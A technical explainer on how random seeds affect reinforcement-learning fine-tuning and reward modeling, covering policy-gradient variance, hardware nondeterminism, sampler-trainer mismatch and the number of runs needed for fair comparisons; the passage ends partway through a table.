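# Seed dependence in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and reward modeling

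## What a random seed controls in reinforcement learning and reward modeling

A random seed is the number that starts the random-number generators of a training run. The run uses those generators to set the neural network's initial weights, shuffle the training data and, in reinforcement learning, pick the actions the model tries. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more probable. For language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgments of which of two responses is better. Two runs with the same code, data and settings but different seeds can produce models that behave differently.

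In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeated one reinforcement-learning procedure twenty times on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, changing only the seed. The task was to combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, and the reward depended on reaching it. Every run started from the same model, which had been fine-tuned on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples that end by reporting failure, and which already reported many of its failures. After 300 training steps, the share of failed attempts in which the model admitted failure ranged from 26% to 90% across the twenty runs, with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. The share of problems solved stayed between 34% and 49%, and its standard deviation was roughly a quarter as large.

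### The policy-gradient loop

The policy is the model that learns to act. For a language model it is the probability distribution over responses to a prompt, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\theta$ the model's weights. A rollout is one response, or one episode of a game, that training samples from the policy. A policy-gradient method samples rollouts, scores each one, compares the score with a baseline (an estimate of how well the policy usually does) and then changes the weights so that rollouts above the baseline become more probable and those below it less. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, makes this update after a response $y$:

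$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(r(x,y) - b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward, $b$ the baseline and $\alpha$ the step size. The last factor is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, a solution earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the baseline is 0.4. The reward minus the baseline is then +0.6 for a correct response and −0.4 for a wrong one. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, and a good baseline reduces the update's variance. Some variance always remains because $y$ is drawn at random. Two runs with identical weights and the same prompt, but different seeds, will usually draw different responses and take different steps.

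PPO (proximal policy optimization) refines this in two ways. First, it trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward that the policy can expect from a given point, and uses this prediction as the baseline. Second, it limits how much the objective can gain from any one batch of rollouts. It computes the ratio $\rho$ of an action's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that sampled it, and maximizes the smaller of $\rho \hat A$ and $\text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A$, where $\hat A$, the advantage, is the score relative to the baseline. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good action that has already become 20% more probable no longer contributes to the gradient.

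GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps the clipping and drops the value function. *WinDOM* (Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a model with 2 billion parameters to click on the right element of a screenshot. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of eight responses. The baseline is their average reward, and each response's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight responses to a mathematics problem are correct and earn 1, while the other five earn 0, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48. Each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. For a problem that the model solves one time in ten, all eight fail in 43% of groups ($0.9^8$), so chance determines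 whether the model learns from the problem on that pass. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), which trained a language model of about a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, reports this effect for two seeds. At the start of training, 184 of the 256 samples in a batch carried a gradient under one seed, and 112 did under the other.

### Where the reward comes from

No program can compute how good a summary or a piece of advice is. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, in which a person has marked one of two responses to the same prompt as better, and train a reward model to give any single response a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, state it for a reward model $r$ as the probability that people prefer response $y_2$ to $y_1$:

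$$p(y_1 \prec y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the reward model gives one summary 1.5 and another 0.5, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first summary 73% of the time. Training maximizes the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choices people made. This pair contributes $\log 0.73 = -0.31$ if the annotator chose the first summary and $\log 0.27 = -1.31$ if the annotator chose the second. In the second case, the update pushes the two scores toward the opposite order.

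This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, and adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for a given prompt doesn't change how well it fits the data. Two reward models could therefore agree on every pair and still give scores that can't be compared with each other. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

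RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses the finished reward model as the reward for a policy. The usual objective, which Eisenstein and colleagues also use, is to find the policy $\pi$ that makes the following average as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

The average is over training prompts $x$ and responses $y$ sampled from $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, typically a model fine-tuned on good example responses. The term with $\lambda$ is the KL penalty, in which the average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the old one. For a response that has become twice as probable, the logarithm is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the further the policy can move from $\pi_0$ to increase reward. The penalty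 limits how far the policy can move toward responses that the reward model scores wrongly, but it doesn't correct the scores.

A reward model can also improve outputs without further training of the policy. In best-of-n, the policy samples $n$ responses and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. This also moves the distribution of outputs away from the original policy, but the KL divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.19 for two samples and 1.84 for sixteen.

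When a program can check the answer, developers can train without a reward model, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, contrasts the learned reward model in RLHF with the program in RLVR, which may be a unit test or an exact-match check. The program can also give partial credit. Li Chen and colleagues gave 0.1 for output that a parser could read and up to 1 more depending on how close the click was to the center of the target. RLVR runs often omit the KL penalty too. Li Chen and colleagues omitted it, as did Feng and colleagues in their main runs.

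### What the seed sets at each stage

A language model passes through several training stages before anyone uses it, and each draws its own random numbers.

- In pretraining, the seed sets the network's initial weights and the sample or order of the text it learns from. Eisenstein and colleagues isolated this by pretraining five models from scratch at each of three sizes, identical except for the seed.
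- In reward-model training, developers usually replace the layer that predicts the next word with a new one that outputs a single score. The seed sets the new layer's starting values and the order of the preference pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned each of their five pretrained models with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size and let them tell the effect of one stage from that of the other.
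- Many developers save memory with LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices (adapters). One matrix of each pair normally starts at zero and the other at random values, so every run begins with the same behavior, but the random values affect which way the first updates go. In the reinforcement learning of *DAGent* (2026), which trained a research agent with 8 billion parameters, the seed entered through this initialization and the shuffling of the prompts.
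- In reinforcement learning itself, the seed sets the order of prompts and the sampling of responses. It sometimes sets the choice of prompts too: Li Chen and colleagues used it to draw 8,000 training prompts from a larger pool. Their starting policy was identical to the byte across seeds.

In simulated control and games, by contrast, the policy commonly starts from random weights. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) studies agents that navigate small grid worlds. The training seed there fixes the initial weights, the order in which the agent visits the training maps, and the sampling of its actions.

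*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares two of these sources in pretraining, with five runs of a 300-million-parameter model for each setting. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both initialization and data order varied, 0.0076 when only initialization varied, and 0.0072 when only data order varied. With five runs, each estimate is uncertain by about a third, which is too much to rank the three settings. Either source alone seems to produce most of the spread, so fixing only one would probably not make runs reproducible. The comparison doesn't measure how much variation response sampling adds in reinforcement learning, because pretraining data don't depend on what the model does.

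What a seed controls also depends on the code. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that read images and text, reports that its seed setting controlled the initial weights but not the shuffling of the data. All three seeds trained on the same batches in the same order, so the paper treats its reported spread as a lower bound. "Three seeds" can therefore describe quite different experiments. A seed also does not fix the order of additions on parallel hardware, which affects rounding. Feng and colleagues note that changing the graphics processor can alter the generated text from the first training step.

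### Three kinds of variation

Scores in reinforcement learning vary for largely unrelated reasons. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates three kinds of variation. Run-to-run variance is the spread of results across independent training runs of the same configuration. Evaluation noise is the spread of scores across rollouts of a fixed policy, meaning repeated tests of one finished model. The third kind is fluctuation over time within one run, between checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training.

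Evaluation noise inflates any naive estimate of run-to-run variance, because each run's score carries some of it. If the noise is independent from test to test and each model takes the test $m$ times, then

$$\text{observed variance between runs} = \sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}{m}$$

Suppose the true scores of models from different runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a single test adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The measured scores will then have a standard deviation of 3.6 points with one test per model and 2.2 with nine. More tests bring this figure closer to 2, but not below it. *Memory or a Clock?* applies a fuller version of this calculation to 30 seeds per architecture. It measures the noise by testing the same weights on the same map several times. It also separates out the variation from maps that are hard for every agent and the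 variation from maps that are hard only for agents from some seeds.

The share of an apparent seed effect that is noise varies widely with the measurement. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined labels that sort RLVR training problems by difficulty, based on how often a model solves each problem in 32 attempts. The sets of problems identified using models from different seeds had an overlap of 0.751, where 1 means identical sets. Two evaluations of the same model had an overlap of only 0.798, so resampling a fixed model reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between seeds.

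Li Chen and colleagues' models always output the most probable token, and three tests of one checkpoint on different processors each gave 278 correct answers out of 510. The differences they found between three seeds, at most 0.9 points on any of three benchmarks, must therefore come from training. The benchmark is still imprecise, because the choice of its 510 questions alone leaves a standard error of about 2 points in estimating the model's accuracy on new questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which also tested without randomly sampling tokens, found that the variance between its fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report as their error bar.

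The same check applies to the twenty retrained models. Each answered 480 times and failed in roughly 250 to 320 of those attempts, so if the attempts are independent, chance in sampling the answers would move a disclosure rate by about 3 points. That is far too little to explain a gap between 26% and 90%.

Accuracy fluctuates between checkpoints, so the choice of checkpoint can change which run looks better. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, the first seed reached its best accuracy, 55.3%, at step 150 of 200 and ended 3.3 points lower. The second seed reached its best, 53.6%, at the last step. The first run is therefore ahead when comparing best checkpoints but behind when comparing final ones.

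Because a large training run is too expensive to repeat, *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, proposes estimating noise from the variation among a single run's last few checkpoints. Verma rules out using this estimate to decide how many seeds a comparison needs, and on that narrower question he is right. Two runs can each settle at a steady score while those scores differ, so the variation within either run doesn't measure the difference between them.

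## Why policy-gradient training turns small random differences into large ones

A policy-gradient run samples its training data from the model it is training. If a run happens to draw a few high-scoring responses of one kind early on, the update makes that kind more likely, so the next batch contains more of it and the next update reinforces it further. A run with different early draws soon trains on different data. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this growth of an early difference the cascading effect.

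Supervised training on a fixed dataset lacks this loop. Two runs that shuffle the data differently still see the same examples, with the same target answers, by the end of each pass. Their final weights can differ because a neural network's loss has many low points and the order of the data affects which one a run reaches, but neither run can remove examples from its training set. Seed effects in fine-tuning can still be large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, accuracy varied more between three LoRA fine-tunes of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed than it did with any change of data or recipe. All three nevertheless wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, as intended.

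### Two examples worked by hand

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions that both always earn a reward of 1, so neither is better. The policy is a softmax over two parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, so it picks the first action with probability $\sigma(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$. Both parameters start at 0, which makes the actions equally likely. Training uses REINFORCE with a step size of 1 and no baseline. If the run draws the first action, the gradient of its log-probability is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for $\theta_1$ and $-0.5$ for $\theta_2$. The update raises $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ to 1, and since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, the probability of the first action rises to 73%. If the run had drawn the second action, that probability would have fallen to 27%.

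At the next step, a run at 73/27 has a 73% chance of drawing the first action again, which moves it to 82/18, and a 27% chance of drawing the second, which moves it to 39/61. The second move is larger because that action was less probable. The average change in $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ is zero ($0.73 \times 0.54 - 0.27 \times 1.46$), so the updates don't favor either action on average, but they don't return the policy to 50/50 either. After two steps, 73% of runs are at 82/18 or 18/82. A run that reaches 99/1 draws the rarer action only about once in a hundred samples, so it tends to stay there for a long time.

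A baseline removes this drift. With $b = 1$, the reward minus the baseline is zero whichever action the run draws, so the policy stays at 50/50. A baseline also helps when the rewards differ. Suppose the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0. Without a baseline, drawing the first action raises $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ by 1, while drawing the second changes nothing. With a baseline of 0.5, either draw raises the difference by 0.5, because drawing the second action now lowers its probability, so two runs with different seeds would take the same first step.

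GRPO's group average gives the same protection. If both actions earn a reward of 1, every response's reward equals the group average, so the policy doesn't change.

The protection disappears once the group contains responses with different scores. Suppose there are three possible responses, each with probability one third, and two are correct but use different methods, while the third is wrong. The average reward is 2/3, so a correct response scores 1/3 above average. With a step size of 1 and no division by the standard deviation, drawing the first method once makes it about 40% more probable than the second, although both earn the same reward. Larger groups tend to contain both methods in similar numbers, which reduces this drift but doesn't eliminate it. The drift may partly explain why runs of one configuration can solve about the same number of problems yet behave quite differently.

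Rare behaviors give chance another way in. Suppose that a rewarded behavior appears with probability 1 in 10,000 per sample, and the run draws 512 samples per step. The probability that a run hasn't seen the behavior after 10 steps is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{5120} \approx 0.60$$

About 60% of runs have therefore had no chance to reinforce the behavior. Half of runs sample it within 14 steps, but 8% still haven't after 50. These figures assume that updates on other responses don't change the behavior's probability, though real updates may.

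The first sample of the behavior matters because it causes a large update. In a GRPO group of eight with one success and seven failures, the success gets an advantage of $0.875/0.33 = 2.65$, about twice what each correct response gets when three of eight succeed. If a few such updates raise the behavior's probability to 1 in 1,000, the run will sample it about every second step, and at 1 in 100 it will sample it about five times per step. One run can be reinforcing the behavior in every batch while another with the same settings has yet to sample it. How much of this gap remains depends on how long training lasts. If every run eventually samples the behavior and learns it fully, the seeds differ mostly in timing. A fixed budget of steps, or an early update that makes the behavior even rarer, can make the difference permanent.

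### Releasing one source of randomness at a time

Nagarajan and colleagues measured how much individual sources of randomness changed the results, whereas Henderson and colleagues had varied the seed as a whole. Nagarajan and colleagues used deep Q-learning, which is not a policy-gradient method. It trains a network to predict the future reward of each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. Its actions still affect its later training, because it learns from a store of its own past moves.

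The researchers first wrote an implementation in which repeated runs gave identical weights. They then trained groups of five agents on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million steps, letting one source of randomness vary in each group and holding the rest fixed. Every 250,000 steps, each agent played 100 games from 100 fixed starting positions without random moves. This evaluation added no noise, so differences between scores came from the trained networks.

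| Source left free | Mean final score | Standard deviation, final | Standard deviation, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| Initialization | 108.6 | 47.4 | 31.0 |
| Minibatch sampling | 132.8 | 8.9 | 33.0 |
| Game environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 8.7 |

The GPU row shows the feedback most clearly. These five agents started from identical weights, explored with the same random numbers and played the same deterministic game. They differed only in rounding, which didn't change any of their moves for tens of thousands of steps. By the end, their scores had a standard deviation of 12% of the mean.

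Minibatch sampling, the choice of which stored moves to learn from, has the largest standard deviation for best checkpoints (33.0) but the smallest nonzero one for final networks. The reversal is due to one agent that scored over 200 at its best evaluation. Scores in this experiment jumped sharply between consecutive evaluations, even in the fully deterministic run, so each run's maximum partly reflects luck. The 33.0 is therefore weak evidence that minibatch sampling matters more than initialization.

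Five runs are too few to rank most of the other sources. Nagarajan and colleagues found no significant difference in variance between initialization and exploration. For final networks, initialization did differ from GPU arithmetic, at a lenient significance level of 0.1. The environment row isn't comparable with the rest because the researchers made the game random by repeating the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which made it much harder. That group's final spread was 38% of its low mean, second only to initialization at 44%.

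### Runs that fail early

A large standard deviation can come from a moderate spread among all runs or from a few runs that learned nothing. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, found many such failed runs in simulated robot control. They trained an agent from camera images alone, using 40 seeds on each of the five tasks with the highest relative variance in a standard suite. On the two-legged walking task, several runs hadn't improved after 500 of the 1,000 training episodes, and most of those never did. Among the runs that did learn this task, the spread was fairly small.

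To test whether initialization caused the variance, they started pairs of runs from the same weights and initial experience, with all other randomness independent. The scores within pairs were almost uncorrelated. Replacing some of a trained agent's actions with random ones reduced its reward gradually, so the tasks did not require a precise sequence of moves. Starting with an image-processing network from a successful run didn't remove the variance either.

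They traced the cause to the last step of the policy network, which passes each output through tanh. This function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Its slope is $1 - \tanh^2$, which is 0.75 at an output of 0.5 but only 0.002 at 0.999. When the numbers entering tanh grew too large, the agent took near-maximal actions and the gradient almost vanished, so training could barely change the policy. All the runs seemed to begin in this state, and the minority that never escaped it failed.

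Bjorck and colleagues therefore rescaled the features before the final layer to a fixed length, penalized large inputs to tanh, and added an extra image-learning objective early in training. With 40 seeds on the walking task, the standard deviation fell from 350 to 6, and the mean reward rose from 769 to 964. Averaged over the five tasks, the standard deviation fell from 181 to 82 and the mean rose from 405 to 594. A version with two further changes, tested on 21 tasks, cut the average standard deviation by more than a factor of three. The rise in the mean matters because a method can also reduce variance by making all runs equally bad. One normalization they tried did roughly that, lowering the standard deviation to 105 and the mean to 279.

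Much of the remaining spread came from sparse-reward tasks, which were four of the five most variable after the first round of fixes. The calculation about rare behaviors suggests why, since an agent can't learn from a reward it hasn't found yet.

Changing only the initial weights produced a large spread in Breakout, but sharing the initial weights did little to make two runs alike in robot control. The two studies used different algorithms and tasks, but both results could hold in a single system. If training amplifies small differences strongly enough, any one source of randomness can make runs diverge, so they will still diverge after another source is removed. Bjorck and colleagues used ten pairs of runs per task, which rules out a dominant effect of initialization more convincingly than a modest one. Their fixes reduced the spread without controlling any random numbers, so reducing amplification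 seems more promising than controlling the seed.

### Rounding in language-model training

Language-model training adds hardware effects that a seed doesn't control. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces them to the way computers add numbers of limited precision. In double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change $10^{20}$. A different order, $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$, gives 0.1. A language model adds thousands of products at every layer, so the order of addition affects the last digits of its output.

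The same prompt can get slightly different probabilities depending on how many other requests reach the server at that moment. The server processes several requests together as a batch, and its kernels (the low-level routines that run on the processor) divide up a sum differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. For text generation, Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the order changes because a graphics processor's parallel cores finish unpredictably. The usual operations don't depend on which core finishes first, and repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time.

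To show the effect, the laboratory gave a model with 235 billion parameters the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and had it always choose the most probable token. The model produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. Reinforcement learning normally samples tokens at random, but a tiny change in probability still occasionally changes which token is drawn, and the rest of the response then diverges.

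Splitting the model over several processors raises the same problem, because the number of processors affects the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses this with kernels that combine partial sums in a fixed tree.

#### Two programs for one policy

Reinforcement learning usually runs the policy in two programs. A fast engine generates the responses, and a separate training program recomputes the probability of each token to get the gradient. Both use the same weights, but their kernels and rounding differ, so the engine's distribution $\mu$ differs from the trainer's distribution $\pi$. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the update treats responses sampled from $\mu$ as if they came from $\pi$, so even the average gradient points in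 a slightly wrong direction, and taking more samples doesn't remove this bias.

The discrepancy grows with response length. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities differ at each token by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over a 4,000-token response, the total error has a standard deviation of $0.01 \times \sqrt{4000} = 0.63$, and an error of that size changes the probability of the whole response by a factor of almost two. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each response's update by $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. These weights vary a lot between responses, so implementations often cap them or discard extreme cases, which brings back some bias.

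Qi and colleagues blame BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training, which covers a huge range but spaces its numbers coarsely. The next number above 1 is 1.0078 in BF16, compared with 1.00098 in FP16, which also uses 16 bits. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) examines how the same coarse spacing can erase small weight changes.

The main test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on them. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then deteriorated. The most stable correction reached 95% but learned slowly. Switching both programs to FP16 raised accuracy to 99%, even with a plain importance-weighted policy gradient.

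The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a router scores many subnetworks (experts) at each layer and sends each token through only the top few. If two experts nearly tie for the last place, a rounding difference can swap them, so a tiny error abruptly changes the computation. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared the two programs on about 20 million tokens generated by a 30-billion-parameter model of this type. About 10% of router decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

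As a remedy, Ma and colleagues record which experts the sampling engine used and make the trainer use the same ones. This reduced the KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of an 8-billion-parameter model without experts, and slowed training by about 3%. In one configuration, ordinary GRPO collapsed at step 120, and they report that replaying the experts prevented collapse. They scored each method by its best checkpoint in a single training run, so the evidence that replay prevents collapse is stronger than the evidence for small differences in final accuracy.

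### Whether determinism stabilizes training

Thinking Machines Lab used three runs on mathematics problems to test whether deterministic software makes reinforcement learning stable. The run with no correction for differences between the sampler and the trainer collapsed, with a large spike in the loss around step 318. A run in which the two programs agreed to the last bit trained smoothly, as did a run with importance weighting, in which the KL divergence between them stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. Exact agreement was therefore unnecessary for smooth training in this setting. Each condition had only one run, so the seed could have affected whether and when the collapse came.

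Qi and colleagues note that deterministic inference doesn't by itself address the mismatch between sampler and trainer. A deterministic sampler gives the same output each time for the same input, but it can still round differently from the trainer every time, and training would then collapse the same way on every run.

Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, compiled the sampler, the trainer, both or neither. Compiling a model merges several operations into one kernel, which can keep intermediate results in 32 bits, while separate kernels round them to 16 bits in between. Training stayed stable when both programs were compiled or neither was, although a small disagreement between them remained. It collapsed when only one was compiled, whichever one it was. Since BF16 training was stable with neither program compiled, coarse rounding can't be the whole cause. The claim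 that precision is the root of the problem therefore needs qualifying, because higher precision helps when it brings the two programs closer together.

They then left the sampler alone and changed where the trainer rounds. Matching the sampler's rounding only in the calculation that encodes token positions prevented collapse in all four models tested. Yet in the three models where they measured the effect at fixed weights, this change reduced the average disagreement by just 3% to 22%, so average disagreement is evidently a poor guide to stability. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places affect the updates more than errors in others, which would fit the result but remains untested. All four were Qwen models trained on mathematics, so it's unclear whether matching the same calculation would prevent collapse in other models or tasks.

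The evidence supports only the claim that large or badly placed disagreement between sampler and trainer can destabilize training, and that exact agreement is one of several ways to prevent this. Preventing collapse might also narrow the spread across seeds, as rescuing failed runs did in robot control. To find out, researchers would have to train with several seeds, with and without the fix, and compare the standard deviations.

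### Why reproducing one seed leaves the spread across seeds

RL training can be made fully reproducible. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two independent GRPO runs of an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical training curves. This required fixed-order kernels in the sampler, a seed for each request so that random sampling repeats exactly, and deterministic settings for the trainer's gradient calculations and communication between processors. Deterministic sampling was about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

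A run's final score is a function $f(s, h)$, where $s$ is the seed and $h$ is everything the hardware does differently from run to run. Deterministic software holds $h$ fixed, so repeating seed 1 always gives $f(1, h)$. But $f(2, h)$ can still differ from $f(1, h)$, because the two runs start from different random numbers, sample different responses and train on different data.

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, tested the effect of the seed directly by using PPO to train a simulated drone to hover, in a simulator they had built to be deterministic. Five runs with the same seed produced identical weights at every checkpoint and a final return (total reward per episode) of 18.43 each time. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. They evaluated every checkpoint on the same 20 test episodes, so the difference came from training.

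The Breakout figures suggest that making GPU arithmetic deterministic may reduce variation very little. If the effects of GPU arithmetic and initialization were independent and additive, their combined standard deviation would be $\sqrt{15.7^2 + 47.4^2} = 49.9$, and deterministic arithmetic would reduce it to 47.4. Even this reduction is doubtful, because the cascading effect can amplify differences in initialization to full size without any rounding differences.

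Determinism is useful for finding bugs, since a researcher can replay a failed run exactly and inspect the step where it went wrong. It is less useful for comparing algorithms. Once two algorithms with the same seed make different updates, their policies sample different data, and the shared random numbers no longer affect both runs in the same way. The near-zero correlation between runs with shared starting points in robot control suggests that using the same seed may cancel very little of the luck in a comparison. Others can reproduce a result from a single reported seed, but that result may still be far from what the algorithm typically achieves.

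## The reproducibility problem in deep reinforcement learning and how many runs a comparison needs

If a researcher trains two algorithms once each and one scores higher, the gap may come from the seeds. Averaging over several seeds makes this less likely, but papers on deep reinforcement learning in the 2010s commonly averaged over five runs or fewer. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups used simulated robots and Atari games to show how misleading averages over so few runs can be, and worked out how many runs a fair comparison needs.

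### One algorithm, two learning curves

*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments that trained simulated robots with two policy-gradient algorithms. TRPO (trust region policy optimization), the forerunner of PPO, limits the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns from a store of past moves, as deep Q-learning does, but its actions are continuous quantities such as the force on a joint. The robots were Half-Cheetah, which has to run, and Hopper, a single leg that has to hop without falling over.

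After tuning the settings, they trained ten runs that differed only in seed, divided them at random into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. For TRPO on Half-Cheetah, the two average curves differed significantly, with $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$. The statistic $t$ is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error, and $p$ is the probability of a difference at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution. Both groups did come from the same distribution, so a researcher who called one "baseline" and the other "new method" would have reported an improvement that didn't exist. The same split on Hopper gave $t = 2.22$ and $p = 0.18$, which is not significant.

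*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports exactly the same $t$ and $p$ for TRPO on Half-Cheetah as Islam and colleagues' paper. The two papers share authors, so this is probably one experiment reported twice. Both describe the statistic as an average of tests over the whole course of training, which is easy to miss. If it came from comparing five final scores with five others, a $t$ of −9.09 would mean a $p$ of about 0.00002. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of those splits should look significant at the 5% level by chance. The experiment shows that a false difference can arise, which is what Islam and colleagues wanted to find out, but not how often it does.

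Henderson and colleagues also tested PPO and ACKTR, a policy-gradient method that estimates the objective's curvature to choose its steps. They trained five seeds per setting and computed bootstrap intervals by drawing five scores at random from the five observed, with repeats allowed, thousands of times and recording how much the average varied. DDPG averaged 5,037 on Half-Cheetah, with a 95% interval from 3,664 to 6,574. On a two-legged walking task, ACKTR's average was 44% higher than DDPG's, but the interval for this difference ran from −81% to +112%, and $p$ was 0.33. Of the seven earlier papers whose practice they list, two reported only their best runs, and those that averaged all their runs used between three and nine.

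Results depended on the implementation as well as the seed. Three public implementations of TRPO, with the same network size, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on Half-Cheetah. The standard errors were between 140 and 317, so luck with seeds is unlikely to explain the gap between the first implementation and the other two. More runs would only have made each implementation's average more precise. A researcher who compares a new method with a weak implementation of the old one can therefore get a highly significant result that is little evidence of which method is better.

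### One trained agent, many scores

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, examined how much a single trained agent's score varies when it plays the same game repeatedly. They trained agents on five Atari games using ACKTR, PPO and A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm with a learned baseline. They used ten seeds for each combination of algorithm and game, and each trained agent played its game 100 times.

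In one combination, all ten agents had similar, wide distributions of scores. A researcher who tested each agent on only a few games would get ten different averages and might attribute the differences to the training seeds, even though the agents were about equally good. PPO's scores on Breakout covered almost the entire range available in the first level, with a mean of 209.3 and a standard error of 3.2. If the standard error was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of a single game was about 100 points, so the mean is a poor prediction of the next score. The standard error assumes that the games are independent, but only ten agents played them, so it may understate how much the mean would change with ten new seeds.

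Some score distributions had two peaks. On Q\*bert, A2C agents tended to score either well below or well above their mean of 2,425, and rarely near it. Space Invaders scores also had two peaks, but only when the ten agents' scores were pooled, so the difference there was between agents rather than between one agent's games.

Clary and colleagues recommend testing each agent on many games and publishing the full distribution of results. This takes far less compute than training more agents and reduces evaluation noise, but it can't replace additional training runs.

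### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose a researcher trains two algorithms $n$ times each, and the scores of both have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the researcher calls the difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen in 80% of experiments (a power of 80%), the true difference $\Delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because a normal variable falls less than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. Setting $\Delta$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives a special case of the general formula

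$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false positives, $\beta$ the accepted rate of missed differences, and the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 in this example. If the spread is 5 points and the gain 2 points, $n = 2 \times 25 \times 7.85 / 4$, or about 98 runs of each algorithm. If the spread is 1 point, the same gain needs about 4.

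| Spread between runs | Runs per algorithm for a 2-point gain, by the formula | The same, with a t-test |
|---|---|---|
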